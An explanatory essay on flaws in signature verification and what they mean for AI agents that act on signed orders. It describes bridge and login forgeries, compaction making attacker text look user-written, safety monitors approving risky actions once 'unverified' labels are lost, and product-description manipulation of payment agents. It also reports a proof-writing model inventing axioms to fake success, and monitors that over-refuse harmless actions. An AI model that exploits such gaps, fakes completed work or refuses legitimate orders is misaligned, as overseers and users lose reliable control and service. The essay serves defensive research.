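On 2 February 2022 a thief used a false acceptance to take cryptocurrency worth about $324 million from Wormhole, a "bridge" that lets people move assets between blockchains. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Someone who wants to use ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on another blockchain called Solana deposits it with Wormhole. Wormhole's program on Solana then creates the same number of tokens, which their owner can later exchange for the ether.

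The program on Solana can't detect the deposit on Ethereum, so it relies on a group of "guardians" who watch both blockchains and sign an approval for each transfer. The program requires signatures from more than two thirds of them, or 13 in a group of 19. With enough valid signatures, it creates the tokens automatically.

Wormhole used a program built into Solana to check its guardians' signatures. A Solana transaction can contain several instructions, so one instruction called the built-in program and a later one called Wormhole, which used the result. To confirm that the transaction included the signature check, Wormhole read the list of instructions, which Solana keeps in a special account.

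The sender of the transaction supplied the address of that account, and Wormhole never checked that it was the right one. Kudelski Security's *Quick Analysis of the Wormhole attack* (2022) explains what happened next:

1. The attacker created a fake account containing data that indicated a check of the guardians' signatures.
2. Wormhole read the fake account. The keys named there matched the guardians' public keys, so it marked the signatures as valid.
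3. Another part of the program counted the marks, found enough of them and issued an approval.
4. At 18:24 the attacker used the approval to create 120,000 tokens with no ether behind them.
5. At 18:28 the attacker exchanged 80,000 of the tokens for real ether on Ethereum.

Wormhole accepted the attacker's evidence that someone had checked the guardians' signatures, so the attacker could make a transfer the guardians never approved without breaking any cryptography or stealing a key. An AI would make the same mistake if it obeyed a forged court order because the forger had attached a note saying the signature was valid.

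Requiring many guardians to sign didn't help, because the same faulty code marked all their signatures as valid. No person had to confirm the transfer, so the attacker had the ether four minutes after creating the tokens.

A repair was already under way. In October 2021 Solana's developers had marked as obsolete the function that Wormhole used. Wormhole's programmers prepared an update to a newer version of Solana's software on 13 January, but they did not propose adding it to the main code until 17:31 on the day of the theft. The attacker created the tokens 53 minutes later. The proposal may have tipped the attacker off, but the attacker could also have studied the code earlier, prepared the attack, and acted before the repair took effect.

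The trading firm Jump covered the loss, Fortune (2022) reported. The previous August, Jump had bought a company that helped develop Wormhole. A year after the loss, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, a service connected with some of the stolen assets, to help retrieve them. Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023) describes the recovery.

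### Three days to patch a firewall

On 9 December 2025 Fortinet, a maker of firewalls, disclosed two related flaws in how several of its products checked signatures. An attacker without an account could log in as an administrator by sending a crafted SAML message. The products were vulnerable only if administrator login through Fortinet's cloud service was turned on. It was off by default, but Fortinet acknowledges that registering a device through the device's control panel turned it on unless the administrator opted out.

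Two members of Fortinet's own security team found the flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. As far as anyone knows, they did so before any attacker. But customers had only three days to act before the security company Arctic Wolf (2025) began to see intrusions on 12 December.

The attackers logged in as "admin" and immediately downloaded the device's configuration file. Rapid7's *Critical vulnerabilities in Fortinet CVE-2025-59718, CVE-2025-59719 exploited in the wild* notes that this file often contains hashed passwords, which an attacker can try to guess offline. CISA added one of the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 16 December. Arctic Wolf later described a similar campaign against Fortinet firewalls but had not fully confirmed how those attackers got in.

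### A plugin that looked up to date

In August 2026, attackers targeted miniOrange's WordPress plugin using flaws that its developers had already fixed. Before the fixes, the plugin treated errors as valid signatures and let the sender of a login statement choose how the plugin checked it. Many customers could not have known they needed the fixes.

miniOrange sells the plugin in several editions, each with its own version numbers, but they all share one listing in the WordPress catalogue. The public warnings covered only the free edition, which was safe from version 5.4.5 onwards. Vulnerability databases therefore treated any higher number as safe. A customer with version 16.1.9 of a paid edition was still vulnerable, but 16 is higher than 5, so security scanners reported no problem. WordPress didn't offer an update either, because moving to the repaired version 17 required a manual upload.

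On 16 August the cloud company DigitalOcean noticed someone trying to use a WordPress administrator session from outside its trusted network. Jong reports that the attacker had already used the plugin's flaws to obtain a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies a logged-in user. The false acceptance had worked, but it didn't give the attacker control of the site because DigitalOcean allowed administrator actions only from its own network.

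DigitalOcean then traced the flaws and identified the safe versions of the edition it had tested. Two days after the attack, miniOrange supplied a list covering every edition, which allowed the security company Patchstack to correct its database.

Someone was also scanning for the plugin from addresses in Belgium, Nigeria, Germany and the United States. Jong thinks the scans were opportunistic, because whoever ran them tried the attack on every site without checking its version. Demonstration code for the free edition was public by then. The scans don't show how many other sites let an attacker in.

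### Attacks that look like ordinary logins

A program normally records a successful forgery as a valid signature, so its log may look exactly as it would after a genuine login. When GitHub disclosed the ruby-saml flaws, it knew of no reliable way to tell from the logs whether someone had used them. It had found one possible sign, but this appeared only in systems set up for debugging, and describing it would have revealed too much about how to carry out the attack. GitHub instead recommended looking for SAML logins from unexpected places.

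DigitalOcean caught its attacker in much the same way. The method would probably have failed if the attacker had first broken into a computer on the trusted network. It also depends on someone keeping and examining the logs, and a small organisation may do neither.

Wormhole was easier to investigate because the transactions were public and the missing money was obvious. If an attacker uses a forged login only to copy files, nothing goes missing and the owner may never find out. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent thefts of money and clumsy intrusions.

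The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that a flaw went unused, especially if the flaw existed for years before anyone disclosed it. This doesn't mean attackers used most of these flaws. Many required an unusual configuration, a genuine signed file or control of the victim's network connection, and criminals often have easier options, such as stealing a password.

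## What does an AI inherit when it obeys orders with valid signatures?

Most of the flaws so far let someone log in as another user, pose as a website or alter a document. If an AI obeys whatever carries a valid signature, the same flaws let someone give it orders. The argument has three premises:

1. The AI treats "valid" as sufficient reason to obey.
2. "Valid" is whatever the verifier returns.
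3. Verifiers sometimes return "valid" for an order that the named signer never signed.

So anyone who can trigger a false acceptance can command the AI to do anything it is able to do. This follows from the first two premises alone. The third is needed only to show that such people may well exist.

The usual objections don't all deny the same thing, and some deny none of the premises:

| Objection | What it denies |
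|---|---|
| A sensible AI would also ask whether the order is plausible. | That "valid" is sufficient |
| A valid signature proves that the court signed. | That "valid" is only what the verifier returns |
| Good verifiers don't accept forgeries. | That false acceptances happen |
| Unsigned orders are easier to fake, and forgers fool human clerks too. | No premise, but it asks what the alternative is |
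| Nobody can talk a fixed check out of its answer. | No premise, but it is a reason to let the check decide |

Even good verifiers can accept forgeries. GCVE's *CWE-347* lists 1,476 known vulnerabilities in which a product failed to verify a signature or verified it incorrectly.

Some of these flaws have already appeared in software for AI agents. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can take messages from other services, including the workplace chat app Feishu. According to GCVE's *GHSA-XH72-V6V9-MWHC* (2026), OpenClaw treated the key for checking Feishu's messages as valid even when nobody had configured one, so a stranger's message could reach the part of the program that carries out commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-44109* (2026) rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-44109*, the repaired version treats a missing key as "invalid" and won't start in the affected mode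 without one.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-26319* reports that OpenClaw's plugin for phone calls had the same flaw with a missing Ed25519 key. OSV's *CVE-2026-29606* (2026) describes another bypass in the plugin, which worked only if the owner had turned on a compatibility option. All three flaws depended on the configuration, but none required the attacker to know any cryptography.

With an ideal algorithm, a valid signature would prove that the court signed the order, but an AI relies on a program to check the signature. The programs affected by CurveBall and the Java flaw accepted forged signatures as valid.

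### One order through an AI system

Suppose the AI that manages a company's accounts is several programs. A gateway receives the court's file and calls the verifier. One agent reads the order, another summarises it, a memory stores the summary, and a last agent decides whether to freeze the account. The library's flaws affect the check at the gateway, and every later stage can add errors.

The language model reads text that a different program has extracted from the file, so a parser differential like the one in ruby-saml can cause it to read an order that nobody signed. Even without an attack, the extracted text may include an unsigned covering note or comment, and it may not mark where the signed part ends.

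Values inside the signed part can also be ambiguous. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for signed messages between agents, gives examples. One program reads the internet address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, because it treats the leading zero as marking base 8, and another reads it as 127.0.0.1. One JSON parser turns the number 1e400 into infinity and another reports an error. If an order capped a payment at 1e400, one agent might treat the payment as unlimited while another might fail to read the order. Two separately written verifiers for PCM disagreed on 5 of 879 test messages because of numbers like this, until Ghosh changed the rules to reject them.

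Long conversations can also obscure who wrote what. When an agent's record of its work grows too long for the model, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called *compaction*. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it, so document contents and any text planted by an attacker also appeared to come from the user.

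The researchers tested how this affects Progent, a program that works out from a user's request which actions the agent may take. They modified Progent to work out the allowed actions for each new request. In one test, the user had said which account the rent should go to, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as fact. Progent allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when it worked from the summary, and in none when it worked from the user's own words.

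Compaction could obscure where a signed order begins and ends in the same way. The agent might be left with a paragraph that mixes the court's text with the covering note, and the verifier's result would no longer apply to any particular words.

At the end of the chain, the agent calls a tool to carry out the order, giving it an account number and an amount that the model has written. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a request was authorized from evidence of what the agent then did. It proposes a way to prove the authorization but leaves linking it to the agent's action as an open problem. If the court ordered a freeze on one account and the model typed the number of another, the signature on the order would still be valid.

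### How "unverified" disappears

The verifier's result also has to get from the gateway to the agent that decides, and it can be overstated on the way. For example, a library that has checked only the arithmetic returns "signature valid", a summary changes this to "the court signed the order", and the final agent reads "authorized".

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much such changes matter. A language model acting as a safety monitor had to approve or refuse 40 actions that would be legitimate only with real authorization, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each action stayed the same, but the accompanying note came in four versions. The first made no claim about authorization. The second said the action was authorized, but marked the claim "unverified" and named the agent that had made it. The third made the claim without any such label, and the fourth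 marked it "verified".

The table gives approval rates for five of the 11 models.

| Monitor | No claim | "Unverified" | No label | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

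The first four models approved the actions less often when the warning was present. Without it, they approved them almost as often as if someone had verified the claim. The warning had no effect on Mistral. For an AI that obeys signed orders, this is worse than a flaw in the library, because a forger wouldn't need the library to accept an invalid signature. An unsigned claim of authorization would work about as well as a verified one if the warning were lost before the claim reached the AI.

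Hu then tested whether labels get lost even when there is no attacker. Ordinary summarising models dropped the meaning of "unverified" in 10–13% of their outputs. Models that shortened notes for storage in memory dropped it in 36–90%, depending on the model. When Hu connected a summariser, a memory and a monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

A better summariser kept some wording about the status 98% of the time, up from 59%, but the two monitors in that test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to describe the action as authorized in the main clause and mention at the end that verification was unavailable. Hu concludes that the status should be a separate data field attached to the claim, which the monitor reads directly, but did not build such a system.

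The models in this study were small or cheap, and Hu wrote the 40 actions by hand. Stronger models may heed a warning more reliably, but not if an earlier agent has deleted it.

### Who runs the machine, and how many there are

The AI receives the verifier's result as text or data and usually cannot check it independently. Even if the library has no flaws, an administrator of the machine can replace it with a function that always returns "valid", add a homemade certificate to the list of trust anchors, or edit the order after the check. Any tools the AI used to check the signature again would run on the same machine, where the administrator could alter them too.

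Anyone who steals a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere gains the same power. The company's own staff also have a motive to block genuine orders. If developers want the AI to obey courts even when its operator objects, the operator can make the verifier return "invalid" for a genuine court order.

An AI may also run as thousands of copies that use the same library. Suppose a forger sends an order to 1,000 human clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of believing it. About ten will obey, and almost certainly not all 1,000. If the forger instead sends it to 1,000 copies of an AI that share a verifier, and there is a 1% chance that the forger knows a flaw in it, the average number that obey is still ten, but either all 1,000 copies will obey or none will.

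Using different verifiers doesn't automatically solve this. Ghosh points out that an attacker can look for the most permissive one. If each copy of the AI relies on a single library, using different libraries across copies limits how many copies one forgery can affect, but makes it more likely that at least one copy has a flaw.

### Ten thousand orders and two forgeries

A verifier can be right about almost every order and still be wrong about half of the extraordinary ones. Suppose an AI receives 10,000 genuine orders a year. Of these, 9,998 are routine, such as freezing one account, and two are extraordinary, such as shutting down a power station. An attacker then uses a flaw in the verifier to send two more extraordinary orders.

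| Orders that verify as "valid" | Genuine | Forged | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,998 | 0 | 100% |
| Extraordinary | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 2 | 99.98% |

The overall figure is excellent, but it is no use for judging the power station case. A valid signature makes it almost certain that a routine order is genuine, but an extraordinary order with a valid signature is no more likely to be genuine than forged. The errors are all in one row because someone chose which orders to forge.

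Testing the verifier on random bad signatures wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a random signature would practically never consist of the two zeros that Java accepted. A test with billions of random signatures would have measured an error rate of zero, even though an attacker who knew the flaw would succeed every time.

The 50% comes from assuming that the attacker already has a working forgery. If the chance of that were only 1% in any year, there would be an average of 0.02 forged extraordinary orders a year for every two genuine ones, and about 99% (2/2.02) of the validly signed orders would be genuine. A company might accept that risk for a frozen account, but it is much harder to accept for a power station, especially since nobody knows whether the true chance is 1% or 20%.

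If the AI receives g genuine orders of some kind and f forged ones that pass the check, the share that are genuine is g/(g + f). The rarer the genuine orders are, the fewer forgeries it takes to make a valid signature unreliable evidence that an order is genuine. A real court is very unlikely ever to order the AI to stop checking signatures, so such an order is almost certainly forged, even if its signature passes the check.

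An attacker who knows that the AI examines extraordinary orders more closely can forge routine ones instead. If the attacker forged 200 orders to freeze accounts in the year, about 98% of routine orders with valid signatures would still be genuine and no single forgery would stand out, but the 200 frozen accounts could ruin a business.

### Signed instructions for AI agents

Several proposals would have AI agents rely on signatures much more than they do now. They protect different things, but most assume the verifier is correct.

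*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing the instructions themselves. Each prompt carries a signature, a policy that lists what the agent may do, and a link to the prompt it came from. When an agent breaks a task into smaller ones, the new prompts can add restrictions but never remove them. If the original prompt forbids access to passwords, so does every prompt derived from it, regardless of what a malicious document causes the model to write. A separate program checks the signatures and the policy before a tool runs.

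The design deals well with persuasion, because the model can't grant itself new powers. But an attacker could get through if the checking program treated an error as "yes" or skipped a hash, so it doesn't follow that breaking the design "requires breaking cryptographic primitives", as Rajagopalan and Rao say. The system detected all of their test attacks, but that doesn't rule this out unless the attacks included flaws of this kind.

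*A2AS* (2025) proposes a lighter version, in which software attaches a hash to each prompt and checks it before the model reads the prompt. Engineers choose whether to reject a prompt if its hash is wrong. They make that choice in the program that calls the check, so they can still make the mistake there.

Payments are the most developed area. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published by Google, lets an AI agent shop for a user and prove to the seller, with a signed "mandate", that it may do so. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase. If not, they sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent signs the purchase with its own key. The seller checks that the purchase falls within those limits.

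AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the AI as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, not a language model, to do all the checking. This rule is sound, but the code can still be wrong. A shop may also leave the checking to another company. The shop then inherits any flaws in that company's software, and may not know which library the company uses.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that AP2 mandates resemble in format JSON Web Tokens, whose verifiers have repeatedly let the sender choose the algorithm used to check the signature. A programmer who writes an AP2 verifier can repeat that mistake.

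Security studies of AP2 mostly set aside flaws in signature verification software. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) assume that every implementation follows AP2's cryptographic rules and that attackers therefore can't forge signatures. They still identify 48 threats, eight of them serious in at least one type of system. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also assume sound cryptography. They examined AP2 and three other protocols with a program that searches for attacks, and report 40 new inconsistencies. They found that each step of a payment could be valid while the payment as a whole didn't match what the user had authorized.

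These assumptions are reasonable for studying protocol design. But they exclude faulty verifiers from both lists of problems, so the total risk is larger than it appears from either study.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, show that shopping agents can be manipulated even if every signature is sound. They added text to product descriptions and watched what AP2 agents bought. A single claim about stock or a product's history, with no instruction in it, moved agents from the cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of trials. The purchase was correctly signed and matched the shop's listing.

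AP2 relies on the limits in the mandate to guard against such tricks. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left these limits out, and that the accompanying software reports no violations when the list of limits is empty. An empty list therefore passes the check, like OpenClaw's missing key.

AP2 is unlikely to have caused real losses so far, because few people use it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation in early 2026. Other payment protocols for agents are used more. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days for one of them, x402.

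Agents also have to identify themselves to each other. Under the A2A standard, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the card may be signed and that programs should verify a signature when there is one. A program that follows this wording could repeat the SolarWinds mistake, in which leaving out the signature was enough to get in. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) notes that nothing inherently ties even a signed card to the program that is actually running.

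Ghosh's PCM covers the verifier in much more detail than the others do. If one agent tells another that a manager approved a refund, the message must include a record of the approval, signed by a separate service that the sending agent can't control. The strict rules for checking signatures reject degenerate public keys like the one Sigstore accepted, and they come with 187 test cases so that programmers can compare their verifiers.

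Ghosh tested PCM on 712 false messages, and it accepted ten. In all ten, the evidence was real but out of date. For example, a program had passed its tests but then failed after someone changed it. Models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the messages, though most of those protocols were never meant to check such claims. Ghosh built these models from the specifications instead of running the real software, so the comparison doesn't count bugs in verification software.

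PCM moves trust to the signing service, as Ghosh acknowledges. If that service is wrong or someone steals its key, every receiver that relies on it will accept false messages.

### What the argument leaves standing

An AI that obeys only signed orders is still much safer than one that obeys every order that looks official. Anyone can type "by order of the court", and Hu's monitors mostly accepted such a sentence once it had lost its warning. To forge a signature, an attacker has to find a flaw, steal a key or control the machine, and very few people can do any of these.

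However, a company that trusts its signature check may let the AI do more. An assistant that takes unsigned requests but can only book meetings is less dangerous than one that checks signatures and can shut down a power station. The check makes a forgery less likely to succeed, but a successful one can do more harm because the AI has more power.

People fall for forged documents too, and a clerk who receives a court order probably examines it less carefully than any verifier does. Software is also easier to correct once a mistake is found, because one update can fix every copy. But a clerk who receives a strange order can think about it overnight, ask a colleague or telephone the court. A program that acts on "valid" does none of that and acts within seconds. The Wormhole thief turned a false acceptance into money in four minutes.

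The best reason to let a fixed check decide is that it computes the same answer however urgent or flattering the accompanying message is, whereas a language model reads the attacker's text and may be misled by it. Fei and colleagues used this property to fix the problem with summaries. Their software marks the user's words with a secret key as they arrive and passes exactly those words to the program that sets permissions, while the agent still reads the summary. None of the 40 repeated attacks succeeded.

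That is an argument for refusing every order that fails the check, but not for obeying every order that passes. An attacker can't persuade a verifier to accept a forged order, but they may be able to exploit a flaw in it that lets the order through.

### Can the AI tell that an order is implausible?

An AI could use its own judgement as well as checking the signature. It might notice that a family court has no authority to close a power station, or that the court has never used this file format. This would catch careless forgeries and some genuine orders that exceed the signer's authority.

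It does less against a careful forger. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that has only the text to go on, with nothing to show who wrote it. Let p be the probability that the system acts on a genuine document and q the probability that it acts on a forged one. Then

p − q ≤ D

where D measures how different genuine and forged documents are. (It is the total variation distance, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.) Suppose D is 0.3. An AI that obeys 95% of genuine orders must then obey at least 65% of forged ones, however intelligent it is. If the forger copies a real order and changes only the account number, D may be close to zero, and an AI that refuses half the forgeries will also refuse about half the genuine orders.

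The limit doesn't apply if the AI has other information. It might know that the account holder died last year, or contact the court through a number it already had. Judgement therefore helps most when it leads the AI to look for evidence outside the document.

Models also vary in what they detect. The misleading product claims in Louck and colleagues' study worked on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. Training can probably produce such resistance. But resistance didn't correlate with price or general ability, so a company buying a model can't easily tell whether the model has it.

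Suspicion can also block harmless actions. In Hu's connected system, the "unverified" label made monitors refuse most risky actions, but also between 47% and 100% of harmless ones. Hu then told the monitors to accept only verified authorization. This fixed two models but made another more vulnerable, and Llama began to refuse many harmless requests even when the authorization was marked as verified.

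For an AI that is supposed to obey courts, refusing a genuine order because it looks implausible is also a failure. Extraordinary orders are the genuine ones most likely to look implausible, and in an emergency they may be the most important of the year. Letting the AI refuse also makes it vulnerable to persuasion again. Someone who wants to block a genuine order only has to convince the AI that the order might be forged, perhaps by sending it a few obvious fakes first.

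An outsider would find it hard to tell an honest mistake from disobedience. If the AI or the company that trained it didn't want to comply with a court, either could claim that almost any order seemed implausible. The AI's doubt does less damage if it can only delay an order until someone at the court confirms it, because the AI then has to ask a question the court can answer.

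## What would make signature checks dependable enough for an AI to act on?

Asking a court to confirm an order can catch a forgery that has already passed the signature check. It would be better if fewer forgeries passed, and making the verification software do less is an easy way to achieve that.

### A format with little room for mistakes

A court order could be a file in which the first 64 bytes are an Ed25519 signature and everything after them is the text of the order. A program could open it like this:

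```
open_order(file, court_key):
    signature = the first 64 bytes of file
    order     = all the remaining bytes
    if ed25519_check(court_key, order, signature) is not exactly true:
        stop with an error
    return order
```

The design follows four rules, and each would have stopped some of the earlier attacks.

| Rule | Attacks it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Sign the exact bytes | Mastodon's rearranged "undo" messages, text appended to signed PDFs |
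| Fix the algorithm in advance | "None" and algorithm confusion in JSON Web Tokens, wolfSSL's missing hash |
| Use one parser | The attacks on ruby-saml |
| Pass on only what the verifier checked | Signature wrapping |

The last rule probably gives the most protection. The AI never sees the file, so it can't mistakenly read a forged order or an unsigned covering note in it.

A program that followed all four rules but used ECDSA on an unpatched Java 17 would still have accepted two zeros as a valid signature. The rules also don't cover where court_key comes from. A company could store the key of every court it expects to hear from, which avoids certificate chains and any mistakes in checking them. That might work for 50 courts, but with thousands, someone would constantly be confirming replacement keys, and the company would probably go back to certificates.

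Signing exact bytes doesn't guarantee that two programs will interpret them the same way. PCM, the protocol for signed messages between AI agents, deals with this by rejecting ambiguous messages. According to Ghosh, it refuses any message with a repeated field name, whole numbers too large for some programs to store exactly, or more than 128 levels of nesting. PCM still breaks the first rule because it canonicalizes messages before hashing them, but these strict checks remove much of the danger.

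The main drawback is compatibility. Courts that sign PDFs would need new software, and a gateway that converted their old files would need an old verifier, which may have flaws.

### What a proof covers

A machine-checked proof shows that a verifier gives the right answer for every possible input, while tests show this only for the inputs someone tried. Developers write a *specification*, a mathematical description of the correct results, and then a proof that the code always matches it. Another program checks each step of the proof.

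Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict*, did this for certificate chains. Their program, Verdict, accepts a certificate exactly when there is a path from it to a certificate in the trusted store that meets these conditions:

1. Each certificate's signature verifies with the key in the next one.
2. The names match from one certificate to the next.
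3. No certificate appears twice.
4. The path satisfies a *policy*, a set of further rules about matters such as expiry dates.

This would have ruled out several of the earlier flaws. Botan accepted a certificate that had only copied a root's name and identifier, but Verdict requires the path to end with a certificate that is in the store. The first condition requires the issuer to have signed the sender's certificate, which eIDAS-Node never checked. Preventing Internet Explorer's 2002 mistake, which let website owners act as certificate authorities (CAs), depends on the policy. Lin and colleagues wrote policies modelled on Firefox, OpenSSL and Chrome. The proof checker confirmed that the Firefox and OpenSSL policies require every certificate above the website's to belong to a CA. The Chrome policy failed this test because Chrome doesn't require the root to be marked as a CA.

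An earlier validator, *ARMOR* (Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), covered 27 rules, most of them with proofs, but was too slow for most uses. It took 2.6 seconds on average to accept a certificate chain, compared with 0.05 seconds for OpenSSL, and used about a gigabyte of memory. It supported only RSA signatures and did not check whether the certificate had been revoked or named the right website.

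Verdict checks website names and is about as fast as ordinary software. Using Firefox's policy, it took 157 microseconds per chain, compared with 167 for Firefox itself, though the researchers had turned off some Firefox features that Verdict lacks. On 10,627,993 real chains, Verdict always agreed with Chrome and Firefox, and it disagreed with OpenSSL on seven because of an OpenSSL bug. Verdict can still check for revocation only against a list of known revoked certificates.

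Writing proofs is also getting cheaper. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe CryptoProver, which uses an AI model to write proofs. They used it on curve25519-dalek, which performs the curve arithmetic behind Ed25519 and is part of the messaging app Signal. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99, whereas three people had previously spent five months verifying the same library. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because people had already written the statements of what each public function must do, supplied a library of trusted mathematical facts and chosen the order of the work.

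An early version of CryptoProver reported completing 97.1% of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the model had invented, and ten of those properties were false for some inputs. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but no software enforced the rule. Sun and colleagues added automatic checks that reject invented axioms, weakened specifications and other known ways to fake success.

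### What a proof leaves out

A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. ARMOR rejected five chains because its authors had misunderstood a rule about revocation lists, and the code followed the mistaken rule. A different mistake could make the code accept a forgery, and the proof would still hold. For example, none of ARMOR's 27 rules compares the algorithm named in a certificate with the type of the issuer's key, which is the check wolfSSL lacked. ARMOR is not vulnerable to that attack because it supports only RSA.

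Verdict's guarantee also holds only if the compiler and proof checker work correctly, the code connecting Verdict to the cryptographic library has no mistakes, and the trusted roots belong to honest CAs. A validator proved correct would still have accepted certificates signed with eMudhra's guessable keys.

The guarantee covers only the verifier's result. The calling program can still ignore that result, as eIDAS-Node 2.1 did, or act on text the verifier didn't check.

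Correct parts can also fail in combination. In the Sigstore flaw, which let one signature fit every program, the arithmetic with the zero point was correct. A proof like CryptoProver's guarantees only that the curve library does this arithmetic correctly. Ruling out the attack would have required proving a statement about the whole system, such as "nobody can add a program to an old timestamp". Such a proof is possible, but only if someone thinks of the statement to prove.

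### Verifiers that have to agree

A company could run two verifiers and let the AI obey only if both return "valid". How much this helps depends on how often both fail on the same signature.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Each program decided whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

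About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The programs that shared faults came from both universities. The researchers cautioned that they had studied only one task. Supporters of the method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of those critics of making inaccurate statements.

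Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Again the programs failed together more often than chance would explain, on 429 tests instead of the expected 115. Different models working in different programming languages made the same geometrical mistake. Even so, majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

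That average applies to random inputs, but an attacker looks for the inputs that fail. Of the 48 programs, 21 (44%) failed at least one test. In 32% of all possible groups of three, the majority was wrong on at least one test. Voting therefore cut the average number of failures by two thirds, but cut the share of systems with a flaw an attacker could find by only about a quarter. Requiring all three to agree before accepting would do better than a majority vote.

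Signature verifiers also share mistakes. The two zeros that fooled Java also fooled ecdsautils and, in a different scheme, wolfSSL.

Suppose each verifier has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw of its own, and there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that all of them share. A single verifier is safe only if it has neither, so its risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%. Two verifiers that must agree fail if the shared flaw exists or if both have flaws of their own:

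0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.052

| Verifiers that must agree | Risk with a possible shared flaw | Risk if all flaws were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.1% |

Adding the second verifier removes almost half the risk, but adding the third removes almost none. The true risk may be slightly lower, because an attacker with two separate flaws still needs one file that exploits both. Nobody knows the real percentages. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

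The verifiers must also agree on the text they checked. Both could return "valid" when one has checked the original order and the other a forged one, so the gateway should compare the text each returns, byte for byte.

If an AI requires two verifiers to agree, it will refuse some genuine orders because one verifier is too strict or has a bug. Debnath and colleagues tested 2023 versions of several libraries on two million chains. OpenSSL accepted 1,440,955 of them, and Bouncy Castle, a Java library, rejected 5,253 of those because it couldn't find a path to a trusted root. A system that required both to agree would have refused 0.36% of the chains OpenSSL accepted. At that rate, an AI that receives 10,000 orders a year would refuse about 36. These would probably not be spread evenly, because if one library couldn't handle a court's certificates, the AI would refuse all of that court's orders.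 Java's built-in library failed on the same 5,253 chains, so using both Java libraries would not have helped.

When verifiers disagree about a signature, refusing to act is the right response if refusing is safe. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. An AI that receives a court order has no equally safe default, because ignoring a genuine order can also cause harm. If the verifiers disagree about the order, the AI should ask the court.

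### When the verifier can't tell

A verifier that follows the European standard for checking signatures, ETSI EN 319 102-1, returns "total-passed", "total-failed" or "indeterminate", along with a code for the reason. A signature fails if, for example, the hash doesn't match. It is indeterminate if the verifier lacks the information to decide. This can happen when the verifier can't build a certificate chain, can't learn whether the certificate is still good, or can't tell whether the signature was made before the CA revoked the certificate.

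An AI should not carry out an order whose signature is indeterminate. Someone who has stolen a court's key may be able to block the connection to the revocation service, and if the AI took a missing answer to mean that the key hadn't been revoked, it would accept a revoked key. But the AI shouldn't discard the order as a forgery. Depending on the reason for the result, it can try again later, look for the missing certificate or ask the court for a newly signed copy. If that doesn't resolve the question within a fixed time, a person should take over, because an attacker could block the same connection to delay a genuine order indefinitely.

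If a check can return a third result, programmers could misread it as a pass, as OpenSSL's own programmers did when they treated −1 as "yes". A safer function returns the order only if the check passes, and otherwise returns only the reason it didn't, so a careless caller has no order to carry out.

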